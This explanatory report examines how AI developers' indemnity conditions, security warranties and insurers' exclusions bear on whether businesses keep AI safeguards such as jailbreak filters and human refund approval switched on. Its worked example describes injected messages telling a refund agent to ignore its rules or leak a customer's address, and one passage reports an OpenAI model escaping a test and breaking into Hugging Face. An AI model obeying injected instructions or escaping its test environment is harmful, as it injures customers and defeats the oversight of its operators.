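# Do indemnities, warranty conditions and insurance requirements make businesses keep AI safeguards on?

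## Who promises what to whom, and how the promise is lost

A business that uses artificial intelligence (AI) usually buys it from another company and can often weaken or switch off its safeguards. A safeguard here means any control that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system, such as a content filter, a person who approves the system's actions, a limit on what it can reach or a log of what it did. If the AI harms somebody, the business may have to pay. The company that made the AI may have promised to pay certain legal claims for the business, and an insurer may have sold it a policy that covers others. Both can make payment conditional on the safeguards having stayed on.

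Whether such conditions change what businesses do is part of an older dispute over "regulation by insurance", the idea that insurers can act as private regulators of the people they cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gathers examples from both sides. Supporters point to insurers that audited their customers, enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, while critics point to insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or that encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works at a start-up that insures AI, treats it as settled that insurance sometimes reduces harm, which leaves open how often, how strongly and under what circumstances. There is little record of AI cover so far, so most of the evidence comes from cyber insurance, product warranties and the liability of professionals such as doctors.

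### A retailer's refund agent

An online retailer, for example, might let an AI agent answer its customers. The agent is a language model connected to the retailer's systems. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order, writes a reply and issues a refund if one seems due.

Four parties have a stake in the outcome. The developer made the model and sells access to it. The retailer is the deployer, the business that uses the AI in its own work. The insurer has sold the retailer a policy against legal claims. The injured third party is someone outside these contracts whom the agent harms, such as a customer whose home address the agent gives to a stranger.

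The retailer has two safeguards. A filter blocks incoming messages that carry malicious instructions, such as a text telling the agent to ignore its rules and refund an order that never existed. A member of staff must also approve any refund above $200 before the agent can send it. Neither safeguard is unusual. OpenAI's handbook for teams building such systems, *A practical guide to building agents*, recommends layers of safety filters and handing high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human, according to the auditing firm BABL AI's summary, *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. In OpenAI's own software tools, the model can still determine that an action is needed, but the process then pauses until a person approves or rejects it.

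If the agent gets something wrong, the retailer cannot count on avoiding liability by blaming the software. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight. The airline refused the refund, and a tribunal held it liable for the chatbot's wrong answer.

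The retailer would weaken its safeguards mostly because they are a burden every day, while the harm they prevent is occasional. *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?*, by the software vendor DataRobot, describes each check as using time, computing and human attention. Delay is the easiest of these to see. A filter that finishes before the agent starts keeps every customer waiting a little longer, so OpenAI's toolkit for agents runs input filters alongside the model by default. But the agent may then have already used one of its tools by the time the filter raises an alarm. A retailer can therefore have a weaker filter than it supposes, even if nobody has switched anything off.

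Filters also block honest customers. Typewise, which sells customer-service software, recommends tracking the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards wrongly flag. For the retailer, each of these is a blocked order or an annoyed buyer. Manual approval requires staff, and more of them in a busy season. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200* is a post in an online forum for people who build software for Shopify shops, about what would make merchants comfortable removing manual approval. It proposes replacing that approval with a hard cap on each refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a tamper-proof record of every action. A single post doesn't show how common this wish is, but it shows that a business may drop one safeguard because it believes it has a better one. Doing so would still breach a contract written around the old safeguard.

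Fraud, however, gives retailers a reason to keep human approval whatever their contracts require. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that fraudsters can use their own agents to buy, complain and collect refunds repeatedly, and that automated customer service helps them. The retailer bears these losses itself, but if a customer's home address leaks, the customer suffers first and the retailer pays only if the customer brings a successful claim. Conditions therefore matter most for harms that fall first on customers.

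### The promises

An *indemnity* is a promise to pay another party's losses, usually from claims that third parties bring. For example, the developer might promise to pay the retailer's legal costs and damages if somebody sues over certain harms from the agent's output, on the condition that the filter was on. This indemnity would not cover the retailer's loss from refunding a fraudster, because no third party has brought a claim.

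A *product warranty* is a seller's promise that a product will perform in a certain way, with a remedy if it doesn't. If the retailer bought its filter from a security company, that company might promise that the filter will stop a named kind of attack, and promise to pay a fixed amount if one gets through a properly installed copy.

An *insurance warranty* runs the opposite way, from the customer to the company that pays. *Insurance Contract Law* (2014), a proposal by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission for reforming British law, describes it as a promise by the policyholder to the insurer, with harsh consequences if it is broken. The word has a different meaning in ordinary contract law, where, as an earlier Scottish Law Commission document explains, a warranty is a fairly minor term and breaking it leads only to damages. Breaking an insurance warranty can leave the policyholder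 without cover. The retailer gives an insurance warranty when it promises its insurer that a person will approve every refund above $200. Under the *Marine Insurance Act, 1906*, a British statute, such a promise may concern future conduct ("we will keep approval on") or an existing fact ("approval is on").

A *condition of cover* is something the protected party must do or keep in place for an indemnity, product warranty or insurance policy to pay. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association, gives much the same definition, describing requirements that the insured must uphold to qualify for payment. Keeping the filter on is one such condition, but others, such as reporting a claim promptly, have nothing to do with safety.

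An *exclusion* is a kind of loss or circumstance for which the policy or indemnity does not pay. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2018), a widely used summary of US law, similarly defines it as a term that identifies a category of claims outside the cover. If the retailer's policy excludes all claims arising from AI, the exclusion gives the retailer no reason to filter, because filtering would not restore the cover. If it excludes only claims that arise while the filter is off, it works much like a condition.

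The wording of a policy can therefore hide what the parties have agreed. Australia's financial ombudsman, AFCA, gives the example of a requirement that a car be roadworthy, which an insurer can write in four ways. The retailer's policy could similarly require it to keep the filter on, record its warranty that the filter is on, exclude losses while the filter is off, or cover the agent only "whilst filtered". Australian law treats all four the same, and each gives the retailer the same reason to keep the filter running.

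*Rescission* is the cancelling of a policy from its start, typically because the application contained a false statement. Insurers often learn about safeguards through an *attestation*, a statement by the customer that a control is in place. Suppose the application form asked whether a person approves large refunds, and the retailer answered yes when the true answer was no. Under the rules that the American Law Institute sets out, the insurer can rescind if it reasonably relied on the answer and if a reasonable insurer, knowing the truth, would have refused the policy or issued it only on substantially different terms. It must then return all the premiums, and the retailer loses all cover under the policy, even for claims unrelated to refunds. But rescission for a false application depends on what was true when the retailer applied. If the "yes" was true in January, switching approval off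 in June does not make it false. To act on the June change, the insurer needs a condition that applies throughout the policy period.

### Any breach, or only a breach that mattered

Suppose the retailer's policy requires both safeguards. In early December, with refund requests piling up, the retailer turns off human approval but leaves the filter running. A week later, a stranger sends a cleverly worded message that gets past the filter, and the agent reveals another customer's address and order history. The exchange involves no refund request. That customer sues for $50,000.

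Under the *any-breach rule*, a business loses cover if it broke a condition, whether or not the breach caused the loss. The retailer had broken the condition on approvals, so it gets nothing. The classic case, retold by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, is *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786). A shipowner had promised that a vessel would leave Liverpool with at least 50 crew. It left with 46 and picked up six more in Anglesey a few hours later, so it had a full crew long before it was captured off the coast of Africa. The insurer still did not have to pay. On that reasoning, the retailer would lose its $50,000 even if it had turned approval back on before the leak. Canada's *Marine Insurance Act* (1993) still contains the rule for ships and cargo.

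Under the *causation rule*, a policyholder loses cover only so far as the breach caused or contributed to the loss. The insurer therefore pays the $50,000, because a member of staff who approves refunds would never have seen the stranger's message. AFCA gives the example of a drunk driver whose stationary car is hit from behind. The drinking did not contribute to the crash, so the insurer cannot refuse the claim on that ground. Under the Australian statute, published by AustLII, a policyholder who proves that the breach did not cause some part of the loss keeps the cover for that part.

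If the retailer had turned off the filter instead, and the filter would have caught the message, the insurer could refuse to pay under either rule. Some rules fall between these two. In Britain, according to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, a policyholder who has broken a term aimed at one kind of loss can still recover by showing that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. Showing only that the breach did not cause the loss is not enough.

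In theory, the any-breach rule gives businesses a stronger incentive to keep safeguards on, because any lapse puts the whole policy at risk. But it also lets an insurer refuse a claim over a trivial lapse, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found that buyers, who cannot tell in advance which insurers will do this, tend to choose on price. Under the causation rule, a retailer that turns off the filter loses cover only for the losses the filter would have prevented, so the penalty is smaller but better matched to the lapse. However, someone has to establish what the filter would have done with a particular message, which may be impossible without good logs.

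### What has to hold for a condition to work

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A retailer with generous insurance loses less when an address leaks, so it has less reason to put up with a slow filter.

Conditions are one of the tools insurers use against this, and Trout lists others: leaving part of each loss with the customer, pricing each customer's risk individually, monitoring, and refusing claims after a breach. Trout sets a demanding test for these tools combined, comparing the insured business with the same business uninsured. A condition might lead a business to keep more filters on than it would under the same policy without the condition, but only restore the care that being insured had reduced. A running filter also doesn't prove that the condition had any effect, since the retailer may have wanted the filter anyway.

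For a condition to change what the retailer does, five things must hold together.

1. The deployer knows of the condition. The person who signs the policy probably works in finance or law, and the engineer who switches off the filter in a busy week may never have read it.

2. The cover is worth having. A low payment limit or a broad exclusion leaves the retailer with little to lose. So does near-bankruptcy, because a firm that could not pay a large judgment in any case gains less from having someone else pay it.

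3. A breach is likely to be found. The insurer does not sit in the retailer's control panel, and a filter that was off for three weeks in December looks the same in February as one that was never off, unless something recorded the change.

4. Cover is then refused. An insurer may pay anyway to keep a good customer or avoid a lawsuit. Many insurers told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that they did not use the excuses the law gave them, and a retailer that expects such leniency has less to fear from a breach.

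5. Complying costs less than losing cover. The retailer has to weigh staff time, delay and blocked orders, which it pays for every day, against the chance of an uninsured claim that may never come.

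## What AI developers' and security vendors' contracts require of customers

The large AI developers publish the standard business terms that deployers such as the retailer agree to. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon all promise to defend business customers against some third-party lawsuits over what their models produce, but only when the claim concerns intellectual property, meaning copyright, patents and similar rights. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google withdraw the promise if the customer turned off certain safeguards. None of these indemnities would cover the retailer if its agent revealed a shopper's address.

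Developers first offered the indemnities to reassure buyers. When Microsoft extended its indemnity to businesses that build on OpenAI's models, it said it wanted to address their concerns about infringement liability. The June edition of *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), from SAMexpert, a firm that advises buyers of Microsoft licences, describes the indemnity as a selling point. The conditions were therefore probably meant to limit the cost of a sales promise, so they are unlikely to read like a safety policy. They are also only the standard terms, and a large bank may have privately negotiated different ones.

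### Microsoft's required safeguards

Microsoft's indemnity, the Customer Copyright Commitment, has five conditions. Under the first, Microsoft will not defend a customer that "disabled, evaded, disrupted, or interfered with" the product's filters or other safety systems while producing the disputed output. Under three others, the customer must have had the right to use its inputs, must not use the output in a way it should know is likely to infringe, and gets no defence against trademark claims.

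The fifth condition applies to products whose safety settings the customer can change, mainly Azure OpenAI, which businesses use to build their own software on OpenAI's models. The customer must also have put in place every relevant safeguard listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The list doesn't apply to a business that uses a ready-made Copilot assistant with fixed safety systems.

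Microsoft requires every product on Azure OpenAI to have a system instruction, or "metaprompt", that directs the model to prevent copyright infringement. A metaprompt is a standing text that steers how the model answers users. Microsoft supplies sample wording, so an engineer can comply in a few minutes, and the customer has complied whether or not the model follows the instruction.

The customer must also test each product for output that reproduces other people's content, for instance by red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. It must deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction", keep a report of the tests, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arrives. This is probably the most laborious requirement on the list. It is also the loosest, because Microsoft doesn't specify how many tests to run, what counts as "significant" or when a report becomes too old. A firm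 that did little testing could therefore still say that it had complied.

The other safeguards are filters, and which ones a customer must use depends on its product. For a product that does open-ended writing, the customer must turn on the protected-material filter for text and set it to block passages from existing works. A product that writes code needs the equivalent filter for code, but the customer may set it to only mark matching code and cite its licence, if the customer then complies with that licence. Both kinds of product also need the jailbreak filter, which Microsoft calls Prompt Shield, set to block messages that try to make the model break its rules. Products built on image models, or on OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, need none of these filters.

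The jailbreak filter matters most for general safety. Tricking a model into reciting a novel can work in much the same way as tricking it into revealing an address, so a business that keeps the filter on to preserve its copyright indemnity may also prevent other harms.

Whether the retailer must keep it on is less clear. Microsoft's examples of open-ended text are journalism and writing assistance, so a refund agent that sends short replies about orders may not count. In that case, the list requires only the instruction and the report. The first condition, against disabling filters, would still apply. But Microsoft's technical documentation says customers can turn these filters off and that only "certain scenarios" require them for cover, so it is unclear which text prevails.

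Customers who want speed can choose an asynchronous filter, which flags text only after the service has released it. It resembles the parallel input filter in OpenAI's toolkit. Since 21 May 2024 Microsoft has refused to cover output that the protected-material filter flags after release, unless the output is code and the customer complies with its licence. Output that the filter never flags can still be covered. This is close to a causation rule, because a customer that chooses the faster filter loses cover only for the passages that the filter would otherwise have blocked.

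Microsoft is stricter elsewhere on the list. Suppose the retailer also uses a model to write product descriptions, and a publisher sues over one from March. To be covered, the retailer must have had *all* the relevant safeguards in place in the product that delivered the text. If it never wrote a test report, it has no cover, even if no test would have caught the passage. This is an any-breach rule, but it applies to each output separately, so the retailer keeps its cover for March even if it switches off a filter in December. By contrast, the shipowner in *De Hahn v Hartley* lost his cover over a crew shortage that he had fixed within hours.

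The customer must also "demonstrate compliance with all relevant requirements" when it asks Microsoft to defend it. A copyright suit may come years after the output was generated, so in practice the retailer needs dated records of its settings.

### Keeping up with the rules

Microsoft normally gives customers six months from publication to adopt a new safeguard, but for a new service, model or feature the requirement can apply from launch. Six months is a long time to make a change, but customers first have to notice the new requirement. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* lists revisions to the company's terms on the responsible use of AI in May, July, August and November 2026, and describes the August revision as a minor update for clarity.

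The August edition of SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) found that this revision also changed the copyright conditions. Microsoft removed the mention of Azure OpenAI from the fifth condition, leaving a single rule for every covered product with configurable safety systems. The rule applies even to customers who keep the default settings. The change was small because the old wording already covered other configurable products, but Microsoft's summary gave no indication that the revision affected the indemnity.

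In June, Microsoft deleted the sentence in its main terms that named Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, as a covered product. According to SAMexpert, it did so without announcing the change. Copilot Studio was still covered, but the conditions now appeared only in the separate list. Under those conditions, a customer that connects an outside model to Copilot Studio loses cover for the model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the safeguards required there. A compliance officer who read only the main contract would miss this, and so would the engineer who connected the model. Microsoft publishes more detail than its competitors, but its conditions are still fairly hard to keep track of.

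### How the other developers' terms differ

OpenAI's condition is shorter and vaguer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the indemnity lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features" that OpenAI provides. Because of the words "did not use", a customer can lose cover by failing to adopt a feature, even if it never switched one off. The terms don't list the relevant features or set a period for adopting new ones.

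The approval step in OpenAI's toolkit, for example, is probably not a relevant safety feature when a publisher sues over a product description, but that depends entirely on what "relevant" means. End users' conduct also counts, so a retailer could in principle lose its cover if a shopper managed to disable a filter.

Other exclusions may matter more to the retailer than the one about safeguards. OpenAI's indemnity does not cover beta services, output that somebody modified, or output used with products that OpenAI did not provide. Read literally, the last two exclude much of what businesses do with a model. An employee who tidies up a product description has modified it, and a refund agent works only in combination with the retailer's own order system. Customers have less indemnity to lose by switching off a filter if these exclusions already apply to them.

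Google Cloud offers customers two indemnities. The first covers claims that Google infringed somebody's rights by training its models on their work, and it has no safeguard condition. The second covers the models' output, but it excludes any output where the customer "disregards, disables, modifies, or circumvents" the citations, filters, instructions or other tools that Google provides for responsible use. This exclusion applies even if Google changed the filter at the customer's instruction.

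The word "modifies" appears to be a recent addition. It is missing from another version of the clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, a collection of contract wordings. That version is probably older, because it uses the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model", which Google Cloud replaced in May 2026. If a retailer's filter keeps blocking honest shoppers, the natural remedy is to make it less sensitive, but under the current wording that puts cover at risk just as turning it off would.

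Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no filter clause. Anthropic defends customers whose paid use was "in accordance with these Terms", except "to the extent" that a claim arises from the customer's breach of the agreement, changes to the output, or combination of the output with other technology. The words "to the extent" make the exception depend on what caused the claim. If the retailer breaks Anthropic's usage policy in December and a publisher sues over the March description, the claim did not arise from the breach. The wording still leaves some room to argue that the retailer's use was not in accordance with the terms.

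Anthropic also makes the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review the output, but it does not tie the indemnity to any particular kind of review. It can revise its terms with 30 days' notice, compared with Microsoft's six months, though its terms contain no list of safeguards to add to.

| Developer | What the indemnity covers | Safeguards named | How the customer loses cover | Who proves compliance |
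|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims over output | System instruction, test report, protected-material filter, jailbreak filter | Any relevant safeguard missing when the product delivered the output | Customer |
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over output | "Relevant" citation, filtering and safety features, with no list | Disabling, ignoring or not using one | Not specified |
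| Google Cloud | Intellectual property claims over output and, separately, over training data | Citations, filters, instructions and other tools | Disregarding, disabling, modifying or circumventing one (output promise only) | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over paid use, output and training data | None | To the extent that the claim arises from the customer's breach | Not specified |

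Amazon's indemnity depends first on which service the customer uses. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that Amazon added three services to its indemnified list in August 2026, including an agent for running software systems and another for security work. Amazon will not pay if the output came from infringing material that the customer supplied, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

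A business that buys an AI model through Amazon may be relying on another company's indemnity. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from many companies, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* shows that Anthropic sells its own models there, under its own terms and with its own indemnity. An engineer who moves the retailer's agent from an Amazon model to an Anthropic one within the same Amazon account therefore changes the conditions the retailer must meet, and nothing obliges the engineer to tell the person who approved the original ones.

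Developers protect some safeguards by requiring approval to change them, rather than through indemnities. Amazon lets businesses loosen the moderation of two of its Nova models only if it has approved their purpose, and even then the controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). Microsoft requires approval before a customer partly or fully turns off Azure's general content filters, so a business may have left them on only because it lacked permission to turn them off. The indemnity conditions can influence customers' choices about the settings they remain free to change, which include the jailbreak filter.

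### Harms outside the indemnities

In the earlier example, the refund agent gave a shopper's address to a stranger, and the shopper has a $50,000 privacy claim. No developer's intellectual property indemnity covers that claim, whether or not the business kept the filter on. Nor does one cover a claim over wrong advice, such as the advice Air Canada's chatbot gave.

The developers' terms also make customers responsible for their agents. OpenAI's customers must oversee agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, and are "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Microsoft makes customers solely responsible for any agents they build. Under the terms that SAMexpert describes, this applies even if the customer pays Microsoft's own consultants to build the agent. The consultants promise to work professionally, but the agent comes without a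 warranty, and the customer has to test it and recover from any failure.

Google introduced its terms for agents in April 2025. The current Google Cloud terms make the customer solely responsible for an agent's actions, for deciding which systems it may access and for supervising it. Google also states that an agent's actions "are not Generated Output", which could narrow the indemnity even for copyright. If a retailer's shopping agent copied a competitor's photographs onto the retailer's website, Google could argue that the copying was an action and that its indemnity for generated output did not apply.

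Outside the indemnity, Anthropic caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. It also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. A retailer that spends $1,000 a month on the model could therefore recover at most $12,000 on any other claim, and only if it showed that Anthropic was liable. That would be difficult, because Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and does not promise that the output is accurate.

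For the most dangerous uses, the customer indemnifies the vendor instead. Microsoft warns that its online services are not meant for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or damage property or the environment. A customer that goes ahead must pay Microsoft's damages and legal costs if somebody sues, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. No liability cap limits that duty. ConductAtlas reports that Google extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents in October 2026.

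Human approval of large refunds, the retailer's second safeguard, therefore gives it no extra protection under any of these indemnities. Developers tell customers to supervise their agents but don't make any payment conditional on it. A retailer that expects to bear the whole loss may still keep approval on for that reason alone, since the developer's promise creates no moral hazard. This incentive is weaker where victims rarely sue or where the retailer could not pay. The arrangement also leaves the developer, which may understand the model's failures best, with little money at stake. Some insurers attach conditions to coverage for these other harms, but the deployer has to buy a separate policy.

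### Developers that have promised more

A few makers of autonomous products have accepted wider responsibility. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz made a similar statement about Drive Pilot, a system that takes over the driving in slow motorway traffic. Digital Diagnostics, an American company, sells software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. The company has said it takes responsibility for the result when a clinic uses the product as directed.

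These were public statements, and a contract or a court could give them a narrower meaning. But they do concern physical injury, which the general-purpose developers avoid covering. Use "as directed" is a condition of cover, just as use "with the filter on" is, but the product can enforce much of it. Drive Pilot engages only on approved roads and below a set speed, and it monitors whether the driver is able to take over. The eye software rejects photographs that are too poor to read. Users therefore have less to switch off, and there is less room for dispute afterwards about whether they met the condition.

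A developer that sells a general-purpose model, by contrast, doesn't know whether a customer will connect it to a refund system, a hospital's records or a factory, and the customer writes the instructions and sets the approval requirements. Three examples are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a developer promises more when it controls how people use its product. If so, developers that offered wider indemnities for AI agents would probably let deployers change fewer settings. Deployers with those indemnities would then use agents more safely because the settings were locked, not because of the indemnity.

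### Warranties on security products

Security software makers have experimented with a related promise for longer. Some sell a warranty on the safeguard itself, like the filter warranty described earlier. In *Cyber Warranties* (2020), Woods and Moore, who study the economics of cyber security, ask whether such promises are a "market fix or marketing trick". The answer depends largely on what the seller owes when the product fails and what the customer must do to qualify.

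If the seller promises only to repair or replace the product, the warranty is worth little to a business that has lost its customers' data, because the business must still pay for lawyers, notifications and compensation. Such a warranty therefore gives the business almost no financial reason to follow its conditions.

Vague wording of the customer's duties can lead a firm to do more or less to meet them. A firm that has to take "reasonable" precautions might do more than the seller would have thought to list, for fear that the seller will find some fault. Or it might do nothing, because no engineer can turn that word into a setting. Microsoft's filter requirements avoid this problem because an engineer can check in a minute whether the jailbreak filter is on and set to block. With OpenAI's "relevant" safety features, the customer has to guess which features count.

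Even a warranty that does little to change how customers behave might be a sign of a good product. In economic theory, a seller whose product often fails cannot afford to promise payment for failures, so buyers can take the promise as evidence of quality. The promise is weaker evidence if the seller owes little after a failure or can refuse most claims because the customer broke some vague duty.

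This theory also concerns only the seller's quality. Customers could buy an excellent product and then neglect every duty the warranty places on them, perhaps because the warranty made them feel safe. For AI, the theory gives some reason to think better of a developer that offers an indemnity, but it doesn't suggest that the developer's customers keep their filters on.

### Written duties and default settings

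Contract texts cannot show whether customers obey them, and even a count of customers' settings might not, because some customers may simply have kept the defaults. In an earlier version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, the jailbreak and protected-material filters were off by default, so a customer that needed them for copyright cover had to find out about the condition and switch them on. By a later version, Microsoft had turned them on by default, and a customer could comply by doing nothing.

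A survey finding that most Azure customers now run the jailbreak filter would not show why they do. Some might keep it on to stay indemnified, some because they fear attacks, and many might never have opened the settings page. Usage figures from before and after Microsoft changed the default would help separate these reasons, because the copyright condition applied under both settings. If few customers turned the filters on while they were off by default, the condition alone probably had little effect.

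It would be better to count test reports, because no default setting produces one and a customer has to spend staff time on it long before any claim arrives. A business that holds a dated report, in the form Microsoft requires, on whether its product reproduces other people's work has very likely read the condition and acted on it, although some firms would write such a report anyway for a regulator or their own customers.

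## What insurers exclude, cover and require for AI

The developers' indemnities leave the retailer to find its own insurance for a leaked address or bad advice. Until recently it probably had some without knowing it. Most business policies never mentioned AI, so if the refund agent caused a kind of loss the policy covered, the insurer could not refuse the claim just because an AI had made the mistake. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under silent policies as of March 2026.

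Silent cover gives the retailer no reason to keep its filter. An insurer that doesn't know the agent exists cannot charge less for one with a filter, or require a person to approve large refunds. Insurers mostly lack this information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI when they sell a policy. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters nevertheless thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked better customers than average, though it is hard to see how with so little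 data.

### The new exclusions

Insurers have started to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it. In the United States the changes began with general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures somebody, damages property or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation. Many insurers build these policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists them with Verisk's descriptions.

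Form CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from policies that cover a business's products and finished work. As Verisk describes them, none of the forms makes an exception for a business that ran its AI carefully.

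They also define AI broadly. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. That clearly includes both the refund agent and a chatbot that an engineer consulted while designing a shelf. If the shelf collapses on a customer, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of generative AI, and Lyons expects many such disputes.

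Some insurers wrote their own, wider exclusions. W.R. Berkley's filing bars cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. CSIS points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip the defendant of cover by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions have also spread to professional liability policies, which pay for claims over bad advice and faulty services. Other insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit.

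In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, and the applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, most of them using the ISO forms.

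The 80 percent is a share of requests, not the share of businesses that have lost cover. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it. A lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were applying the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. The best count so far, from Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, is 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, which is small for a country with millions of businesses. A month later, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

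CSIS reproduces a grid, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. The 90 exclusions can overstate the gap in cover, because each kind of policy is meant for only some risks, and a workplace discrimination policy would not normally cover a patent claim. A better test is whether each risk can be insured under at least one kind of policy, and several can. For example, privacy breaches involving AI remain insurable under standalone cyber policies.

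The retailer could therefore lose its general liability cover for the leaked address and still have a claim under a cyber policy, if it bought one. That claim could still depend on the policy's definitions. After an OpenAI model escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a post-mortem with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their policies defined a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. By then, ISO was already drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

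### Excluded whatever the retailer does

No safeguard restores cover under a blanket exclusion, but the retailer still has a reason to be careful because it is exposed to the loss.

Suppose the filter costs the retailer $1,800 a year in blocked orders and lowers the yearly chance of a $50,000 privacy claim from 4 percent to 1 percent. With silent cover, the insurer pays the claim either way, so the retailer is $1,800 a year better off without the filter. With a blanket exclusion, the retailer pays the claim itself. The filter then saves it an average of $1,500 a year (3 percent of $50,000), which is an incentive to keep the filter on but does not cover the $1,800 cost. Now suppose the insurer pays only if the filter was on. Without the filter, the retailer would lose an average of $2,000 a year to claims (4 percent of $50,000), which is more than the filter costs, so it keeps the filter on.

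Under an any-breach rule, the conditional policy gives the stronger incentive because keeping the filter on also preserves cover for the claims that get past it. Under a causation rule, the retailer would keep its cover for those claims even with the filter off, so the figure returns to $1,500. These sums assume that the insurer discovers every breach and that the retailer could pay a $50,000 judgment.

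Exclusions have more influence on whether the retailer uses AI at all, because it can regain cover by returning the work to human staff (though perhaps not under W.R. Berkley's wording). CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal" and expects it to slow the adoption of AI. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, leading insurance law scholars whom the study quotes, think such worries will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies are already paying some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

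An exclusion can still encourage safeguards indirectly. A retailer with silent cover has little reason to pay for a separate AI policy with conditions attached. If an exclusion removes the silent cover, the retailer has a reason to buy the separate policy and meet its conditions. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, expects exclusions to create such "repurchase demand". Whether that leads to safer deployments depends on what the new policies require.

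### Policies that cover AI

Munich Re has sold one such policy, aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. For the refund agent, they might agree that no more than one refund in 200 will be wrong. Such a policy needs a rule about later changes to the system, because otherwise a business that let its system deteriorate would be paid for the resulting errors. Munich Re examines the system before insuring it, as it did with an AI tool for screening mortgages.

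Most of the newer policies work more like ordinary liability insurance. Armilla AI, a Canadian agency that sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, covers underperformance, false output and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million per customer. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits and is aimed at medium and large businesses that use generative AI. It is "claims-made", meaning that coverage depends on when the claim arrives. As with Microsoft's indemnity, the retailer might need old records to show that its filter was on.

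Established insurers have mostly added AI cover to existing products. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL added an AI extension to its cyber policy in October 2024. The extension covers data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It is open only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it does not cover a retailer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

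CSIS attributes that restriction to what an insurer can check. A company that controls its model can show the insurer how it was trained and tested, but a company that rents one can't, because it cannot see inside the model. Developers are also reluctant to take on the risk because they cannot see how customers use their models, so the typical deployer is left without cover from either insurers or developers.

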